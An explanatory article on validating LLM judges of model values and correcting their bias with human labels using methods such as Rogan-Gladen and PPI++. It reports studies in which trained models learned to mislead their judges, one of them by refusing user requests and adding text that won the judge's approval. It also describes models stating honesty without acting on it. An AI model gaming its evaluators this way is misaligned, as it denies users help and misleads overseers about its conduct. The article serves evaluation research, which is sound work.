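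Most of the misleading solutions looked ordinary. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted one that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. The equivalent in a study of values would be a reply that discusses the father's chapter sensibly and then draws a vague conclusion.

These models and judges are far smaller than the leading ones, and the judges answered with a single word without reasoning first. We should expect stronger judges to stay reliable for longer. The experiment is still useful because it lets us compare a frozen judge's score with the truth.

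### Do more careful judges prevent this?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. The researchers trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to match the 0 to 9 scores given by a larger reference model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on those judges' scores.

A judge's agreement with the reference model before training did not predict how well models trained on its scores would do with the reference model. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.88 (Krippendorff's alpha). Models trained on the scores of such judges mostly reached the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but their scores from the reference model rose and then fell, as in the earlier reward-model experiment. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters had a slightly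 lower agreement, 0.86, but models trained on its scores did very well with the reference model too.

Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that the trained models had learned to mislead both judges, even though the reasoning judge had appeared to solve the problem. One model consistently refused the user's request in the more than 100 replies they read from it, and added text that led the judge to approve of the refusal. Rewriting the reference model's instructions to guard against this did not stop it.

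The same model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, also misled a judge that had played no part in its training. On the creative writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, preferred the Llama's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The Llama ranked above Gemini 2.5 on that part, but did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts. Two other models trained in the same way did not do as well with GPT-4.1, so a model that misleads one judge won't necessarily mislead another.

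A judge can also stop being informative without being misled in this way. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen judge scored a model's reasoning during training and gave 573 of 600 logged samples the maximum score, so its scores could no longer distinguish better reasoning from worse. A correlation measured on a validation set with a wide range of quality would not have revealed this, because the training samples varied much less in quality.

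The system in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) learned to lead group discussions by revising a set of written rules, which made its judge's bias unusually easy to see. The first judge had a kappa of 0.29 with human annotators. Training on its verdicts produced a rule that the facilitator must intervene after a fixed number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed. After the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, its kappa reached 0.70 on 50 decision points.

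In Wahi's prompt-optimisation loops, too, the search did not average out the judge's errors but moved towards them.

None of these experiments trained a model on value codes, and most used a stronger model or known answers as the reference instead of people. They still support the fairly general conclusion that training on a judge's score can produce real improvements, especially early on, but that the score can no longer show how large they are.

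### When developers adopt the judge

A judge can influence a model even if its scores aren't used as a training reward. Developers may use the judge to filter training data, choose between drafts, or decide which version to release. They may also use a different judge with similar instructions. Over time, the models produce more of what the judge scores highly, even if nobody intends to exploit it.

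Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, most of which don't use it. The good result encourages developers to build the judge into new systems. Researchers then use the same judge to evaluate those systems, even though it wasn't validated on systems like them.

The evidence comes from search systems. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used 60 systems from a 2024 competition in which people had judged the relevance of the retrieved passages. They compared the human ranking of the systems with the ranking from Umbrela, an AI judge of relevance. They then simulated the systems adopting Umbrela by reordering each system's results according to Umbrela's labels.

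| | Original systems | Systems reordered with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with the human ranking | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in the wrong order | 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 reordered systems, tau was only 0.44, so the judge put 28 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. The judge gave 12 systems scores above 0.95 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, but their scores based on the human labels were between 0.68 and 0.72.

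The reordered results also scored higher than the original ones on the human labels. The developers would therefore have been right to adopt the judge, as long as they stopped using it to measure their progress. The circularity in this simulation is strong because the systems had access to the labels that determined their scores. A developer who only imitates a judge's instructions would probably distort the scores less.

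Hiding the judge's instructions or using several judges may help for a time, but Dietz points out that developers can build these safeguards into their systems too. Because developers can't build in a human assessor as a reusable component, Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgements of current systems in every round of evaluation. A judge of models' values that was validated on last year's models would then need checking again if developers have since used it, or a similar judge, to make their models appear more honest.

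### Does a change in the score predict a change in the outcome?

Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcome of interest. A blood marker may correlate closely with patients' survival, but a drug that improves the marker may not help them live longer. To learn whether the marker can replace survival in future trials, researchers need to compare the drug's effect on the marker with its effect on survival across many trials.

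*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this to AI products. A company changes a prompt or model, sees the judge's score rise, and wants to know, without running a randomised experiment, whether users will benefit. The paper distinguishes four levels of validity.

| Level | What researchers compare | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Judge and human labels on single replies | The judge labels replies much as people do |
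| Cross-system | The judge's ranking of models and people's preferences | The judge ranks these models much as people do |
| Unit | The score and the outcome for the same user in one trial | The change affects the outcome only through the score |
| Trial | Changes in the score and in the outcome over many interventions | A rise in the score predicts a rise in the outcome |

Agreement with human coders is evidence of a judge's validity at the unit level, that is, on individual outputs, but a claim that training improved something usually requires validity at the trial level. Schultzberg proves that validity at the unit level neither implies nor requires validity at the trial level.

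For example, a change to an assistant might affect users' trust only through the honesty of its replies. But if honesty increases trust after some changes and reduces it after others, knowing that a new change raised honesty won't tell us what happens to trust. Conversely, every change might raise average honesty and average trust by the same amount, but for different users. The average change in honesty would then predict the average change in trust perfectly, even though honesty didn't affect any user's trust.

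Schultzberg also ran a trial-level test on data from Upworthy, a website that ran randomised experiments with different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. For each of 183 experiments, Schultzberg compared the change in the rating with the change in clicks. After correcting for measurement noise, differences in the rating explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in the effect on clicks.

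The mismatch between clarity and clicks explains this result better than noise does. A headline that withholds the point may attract more readers, and both changes were measured fairly precisely. The study shows that a precisely measured change in a judge's score can still be almost useless for predicting a particular outcome, but not that AI judges are generally poor predictors. Schultzberg's decision rule, derived from these data, would have sent all 183 headlines to a randomised experiment.

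Establishing a relation at the trial level takes many comparable changes, because pooling different kinds can create a misleading correlation. Schultzberg constructs two groups of interventions with no relation between score and outcome within each group, but pooling them gives a squared correlation of 0.81. Pooling small prompt edits with complete retraining could have the same effect if retraining usually raised both the score and the outcome. Few developers will have trained enough versions of a model on value codes to study each kind of change separately.

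### Did training make the model put honesty first?

If a developer trained a model on the judge's honesty codes, judged honesty might rise from 52 to 88 per cent, as in the earlier table. The model might have become more honest when honesty conflicts with kindness, or it might have learned to sound frank or to say that it values honesty. The judge agreed with people on 93 per cent of replies before training, but that figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

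The last possibility matters because a model can state one priority and act on another. For instance, it might tell the daughter that honesty matters more than sparing her father's feelings, and then say that the chapter "has a real chance with the right publisher". If the judge rewards the declaration, training will encourage declarations. Chiu and colleagues found such a gap in how two models ranked Privacy, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found that models described themselves differently from how they behaved. In that study, the correlation between human and AI ratings of single replies ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference, so a judge may measure some traits much better than others.

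The most direct way to find out what changed is to have human coders label replies from before and after training, mixed together so that the coders don't know which are which. In the example, they would find an honesty rate of 50 per cent both times. Labelling some replies from partway through training would also show when the judge's rate began to differ from the human one.

Coders can be misled too. Wang cites earlier work in which training made answers more convincing but no more correct. Coders should therefore also record something concrete, such as whether the reply states that no publisher would take the chapter. Researchers could also show the replies to people who haven't read the chapter and ask them whether a publisher would accept it. If the trained model is really more honest, more of those readers will know that the answer is no. A reply that only sounds frank or praises honesty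 would leave them mistaken.

A judge that wasn't used in training is cheaper than human labeling and can cover many more replies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains models with smaller judges and uses the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. If the new judge finds no improvement, there is good reason to doubt the original score. An improvement is weaker evidence, because the two judges may share a mistake. One of the training judges in that study, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family as the evaluator. Wang also found that some wrong solutions that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled a Llama judge too, and Liu and colleagues' model misled GPT-4.1.

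Tests that need no judge can help separate the priorities a model states from those it acts on. The developer could give the model forced choices between honesty and kindness, or have it act as an assistant that must decide whether to forward a reader's unwelcome report to the father. These tests should use situations and formats that did not appear in training, because the model may have learned to be honest only in the kind of request the judge scored. Comparing the model with a second one that had the same amount of training, but a reward unrelated to honesty, would show how much of any change comes from training in general.

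Training on the judge's score may well make a model more honest while also leading the judge to overestimate its honesty. If human labels showed honesty rising from 50 to 70 per cent while the judge reported 88, the developer could still say that training made the model more honest and that it now usually puts honesty before kindness in these scenarios. But 16 of the 36 points of improvement in the judge's score would be error, and further training on that score might increase the error without making the model more honest.

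## Can human labels on the study's own replies repair the conclusion?

Researchers can have people label a random sample of the study's own replies, estimate the judge's error on that sample, and subtract it from the result. Suppose the judge scored model A as honest in 50 per cent of replies and model B in 65 per cent, when the true rates are 60 and 55. Correcting each model's score separately would restore the right order. The main drawback is the number of human labels required, which a judge that correlates highly with people can reduce considerably.

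### Correcting a rate with the judge's error rates

The earlier formula for recovering a true rate from a judged one is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 article on screening tests. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose people label 300 random replies from each model, and each sample happens to match the model's full set of replies exactly. They find 180 honest replies from model A. The judge codes 150 of these 180 as honest and all 120 of the other replies as not honest, so its sensitivity on A is 0.833 and its specificity is 1. The corrected rate is (0.50 + 1 − 1) / 0.833, or 0.60.

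For model B, the judge correctly labels all 165 honest replies but only 105 of the other 135, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.778. The corrected rate is (0.65 + 0.778 − 1) / 0.778, or 0.55, which puts model A five percentage points ahead again.

Real samples don't match the replies exactly, and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 magnifies their random error. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a confidence interval that accounts for this error. They also give a formula for when the correction is more precise than ignoring the judge and counting the human labels. For the correction to be more precise, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85.4 per cent on both, even in the most favourable case of a true rate of one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough,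 but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Adding the average human-minus-judge difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Let Q be the judged rate over all of a model's replies. For each labelled reply, take the human code h minus the judge's code j, with 1 for honesty and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

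p = Q + average of (h − j) over the labelled replies

In the 300 labelled replies from model A, the judge missed 30 honest replies and wrongly marked none as honest. The human labels therefore average 0.10 higher than the judge's, and the corrected estimate is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. For model B, the judge wrongly marked 30 replies as honest, so the corrected estimate is 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55.

PPI also works with more than two codes. The judge confused "balanced" with "honesty", so it put models C and D in the wrong order, with honesty rates of 48 and 52.5 per cent. Human labels would differ from the judge's by an average of +2 points for C and −7.5 for D, and adding these differences to the judged rates gives the true rates of 50 and 45 per cent.

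A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

p = H + λ(Q − Q_L)

H is the human rate in the labelled sample, and Q_L is the judged rate in that same sample. If the judge finds a higher rate of honesty in the labelled replies than in the full set, the sample probably contains too many honest replies, so the formula lowers the human rate. A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. When there are far more judged replies than labelled ones, the best weight is the covariance of the human and judge codes divided by the variance of the judge's codes. This weight is 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B.

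Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction is equivalent to this formula with λ = 1/J, where J = Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's J). That weight is always at least 1 and grows as the judge gets worse, whereas the best weight shrinks towards 0. For the judge with 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity and a model that is honest half the time, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is slightly less precise than an estimate from the same human labels alone. PPI++ has about half the variance of that human-only estimate.

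### What a high correlation saves

With unlimited judged replies and the best weight, the variance of the corrected rate is

(1 − ρ²) × σ² / n

where n is the number of human labels, σ² is the variance of the human codes and ρ is the correlation between judge and human codes on that model's replies. Human labels alone would give σ²/n. A correlation therefore translates directly into a saving in labels.

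For A and B, ρ is about 0.81, so ρ² is about two thirds. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 750 human labels per model without the judge and about 250 with the judge and PPI++. Simple PPI needs about 280, and the Rogan-Gladen correction about 380. If the correlation were 0.5, PPI++ would need about 560 labels, and if it were 0.9, about 140.

These numbers are minimums, because if the true gap is 5 points, an interval of plus or minus 5 points would exclude zero only about half the time. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the study would need about 520 labels per model with the judge and 1,530 without it.

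The supply of judged replies is also limited. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that a corrected sample is worth:

N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

N is the total number of judged replies, including the labelled ones. If model A has only 1,000 judged replies, 250 human labels give about the same precision as 500 would without the judge, not 750. To estimate the gap between A and B to within 5 points, people would have to label about half of each model's replies.

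Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. At that level, each human label was as useful as about one and a half labels without the judge. Below about 0.2, the judge helps too little to justify using it. The judge in the earlier table of 200 replies agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, but its ρ² was only 0.24.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no true difference, scored by biased judges. In one case, with a judge whose kappa was 0.81, an uncorrected test found a significant difference about 37 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. With rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest at 0.80 to 0.90 on most agreement measures. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically certain when the judge makes little random error.

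### Can the judge do more than halve the number of labels?

Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't under the condition

0.5 ≤ r ≤ p

where r is the judge's agreement with the human labels on a model's replies and p is that model's true rate. Under this condition ρ² is at most one half, so no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of two. The proof covers codes with two options and labels drawn at random.

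The condition was meant for tests of ability, where p is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. There it means that the judge is no better at marking answers than the model is at giving them, which is likely when an older judge marks a leading model. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible saving was below a factor of two for almost every pair of judge and model. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. Earlier studies that applied PPI to model evaluation rarely gained more than 50 per cent in effective sample size, so the threefold gain for A and B is generous.

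In value coding, p is the share of replies in which honesty prevailed, and this share doesn't measure ability. Models A and B don't meet the condition, because the judge's 90 per cent agreement is higher than their rates of 60 and 55 per cent. A model that chose honesty in 92 per cent of conflicts would meet it with the same judge.

The correlation would be the same if the study instead counted the replies in which kindness prevailed. The limit therefore applies whenever the judge agrees with people no more often than it would by always recording the more common code. Many value judges will do better than that, especially on evenly balanced conflicts, but this doesn't guarantee a large saving in human labels. The judge in the table of 200 replies did better and would still save only about a quarter of the labels.

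In an extreme case, using a judge might not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 94.7 per cent of a model's replies are honest, and the judge labels replies honest at random 94.7 per cent of the time. The judge agrees with the human labels on 90 per cent of replies and its signed bias is zero, but the correlation is also zero. The researchers couldn't know that the bias was zero without measuring it, which would take as many human labels as measuring the honesty rate directly.

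### Sharing one set of error rates between models

Labelling every model separately is expensive, so a study may be tempted to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to all its models. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the corrected gap is then

(q_A − q_B) / J

Dividing by J widens the gap between the models but can't change its sign as long as the judge is better than chance, so applying the same correction to both models can't fix a wrong ranking. If the study pooled its labels for A and B, the judge's measured sensitivity would be 91 per cent and its specificity 88 per cent. Correcting both scores with these figures would increase model B's false lead from 15 points to 19.

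Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as the judge, shows the same problem in real data. The shared correction applied error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
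| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In both subjects, the shared correction was worse than no correction, and its interval was narrow enough to look convincing. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false certainty, but it used twice as many labels and still left the biology interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and did best, although it overestimated Gemma's lead in biology and its interval just missed the true value. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so an unlucky sample of them can still give a wrong estimate.

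Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference in J. In biology, this would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the interval included zero, so an interval that includes zero doesn't justify using the same error rates across models.

A larger shared sample doesn't solve the problem. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated four agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Even when the judge's average error rates were known exactly, applying the same correction to every agent gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. When humans audited a random sample of each agent's own work, the average error was at most 0.3 points for any agent.

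### Labels from a different mix of replies

Lee and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reusing labels. They simulated a case in which 50 per cent of the study's replies were correct but the share in the labelled set varied from 25 to 75 per cent. The PPI estimate was biased, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

For example, suppose a judge has 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and half of the labelled replies are honest but 80 per cent of the study's replies are. In the labelled set, the judge misses as many honest replies as it wrongly labels honest, so PPI makes no adjustment. In the study, the judge labels 71 per cent of replies honest, and PPI leaves that figure nine points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.71 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.80, the true share.

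Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed this with 9,999 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. When they changed the mix of labels used for calibration, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by at most 0.7 points on average. Their own method, which resembles PPI, was off by 14 points at the extremes. When the mix matched, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

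The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore still works when the frequency of each code changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and note that differences in length, style or type of prompt may violate it. The assumption is false for A and B. Labeling a random sample of each model's own replies removes the need for it, because the code frequencies and the judge's error rates both match those in the study.

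### Testing whether an old correction still works

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing a correction learned from one model's replies before relying on it for a new model. Researchers first use human-labelled replies from the original model to learn what human score to expect for each judge score. They then label a small sample of the new model's replies and calculate the average difference between the actual and expected human scores. If the correction still works, that average should be close to zero.

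One study tested this kind of correction on about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 supplying the reference scores in place of people. A correction learned on Llama 3.3 70B passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the larger Llama 3.1 405B and for Llama 3.3 with a different system prompt. It failed for a version that gave deliberately unhelpful replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, that version's reference scores were 0.31 lower than the correction predicted, though it ranked last either way. In a separate test on computer code, a correction also failed when GPT-4o mini judged its own work.

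The test would work well for A and B. Among A's replies, all those the judge marks as honest are honest, and so are a fifth of the rest. If the same shares held for B, its honesty rate would be 72 per cent. The true rate is 55 per cent, and a sample of 50 labels would usually reveal a 17-point error.

Smaller errors are harder to find. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each model or prompt. If the judge mislabels about one reply in ten, a test with 100 labels would miss a five-point bias more often than not. Passing the test therefore supports reusing a correction for claims about large gaps. For a five-point gap, checking the old correction takes about as many labels as making a new one.

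### Errors in the human labels

Both corrections replace the judge's answer with the one the coders would have given, so if the coders are wrong, the corrected result is wrong too. If the coders mistook a tenth of model A's honest replies for kind ones because the wording was gentle, but coded model B's replies correctly, they would find honesty in 54 per cent of A's replies and 55 per cent of B's. Even a perfect correction would then put B ahead, although A's true rate is 60 per cent.

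*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for coders' mistakes if their error rates are known and, among replies with the same true code, the judge's errors are independent of theirs. Value studies will rarely meet either requirement. There is usually no better label to check the coders against, and gentle wording may mislead both the coders and the judge.

A correction based on human labels doesn't help if the codebook's definition doesn't match what the study is meant to measure. For example, if the codebook counts every blunt sentence as honest, more labels will only give a more precise estimate of how often the model is blunt.

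### An audit for a value study

Suppose a study compares four models on five pairs of values, under a neutral prompt and a pressure prompt. That makes 40 combinations. With 250 labels for each, people would have to code 10,000 replies, which is more than most projects can manage.

The team can reduce the number of labels it needs by deciding in advance which claims to make. Comparing the models' overall honesty rates to within about 5 points takes roughly 250 labels per model, or 25 from each of its ten combinations of value pair and prompt, assuming a judge as good as the one for A and B. For a claim about one pair of values under one prompt, all 250 must come from that combination. A claim that pressure changes model A more than model B involves four rates, one for each model with and without pressure, so each rate needs about 500 labels.

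Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition. That may be enough to correct a very large effect, but the interval would extend about 14 points on either side of the estimated gap between A and B.

Within each combination, the team draws requests at random and has people code every model's reply to the same requests, much as Crayton did for follow-up prompts. It can then calculate the corrected gap directly:

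gap = (Q_A − Q_B) + average of [(h_A − j_A) − (h_B − j_B)]

The average is over the labelled requests. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on both models' replies to a request, those mistakes cancel and the interval for the gap between the models narrows. The team should report this interval as well as one for each model. If it compares many pairs of models, it should also widen the intervals to account for the number of comparisons.

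The correction should leave out any labels the team used to tune the judge's prompt. The team can oversample difficult replies if it knows each reply's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. A reply with a one in ten chance would count ten times as much as one certain to be chosen. But in one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, sampling every reply with equal probability gave only about 8 per cent more variance than the best possible allocation, so a simple random sample is often good enough.

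Coders should see the replies in random order, without the model's name, the prompt condition or the judge's code. The team can't hide pressure that is in the user's own message, but it can still hide which result the study expects. At least two people should code each reply independently, and the team should keep their separate codes to check whether the conclusion depends on one coder.

Many value studies write several versions of each scenario, and replies to versions of the same scenario are not independent. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8 per cent of trials, compared with 3.5 per cent when the analysis grouped tasks by project. A value study should likewise group its replies by scenario.

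The team should also fix the number of labels before it starts. Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95 per cent intervals after every reply, up to 3,000 replies, and found that the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5 per cent of runs. A team that wants to stop as soon as the answer looks clear needs intervals designed for repeated checking, which are wider.

A new version of the model, a new prompt or another round of training produces new replies, so the team needs a new sample of human labels. If only the judge changes, the team can keep the old human labels, run the new judge on the same replies and recalculate the correction.
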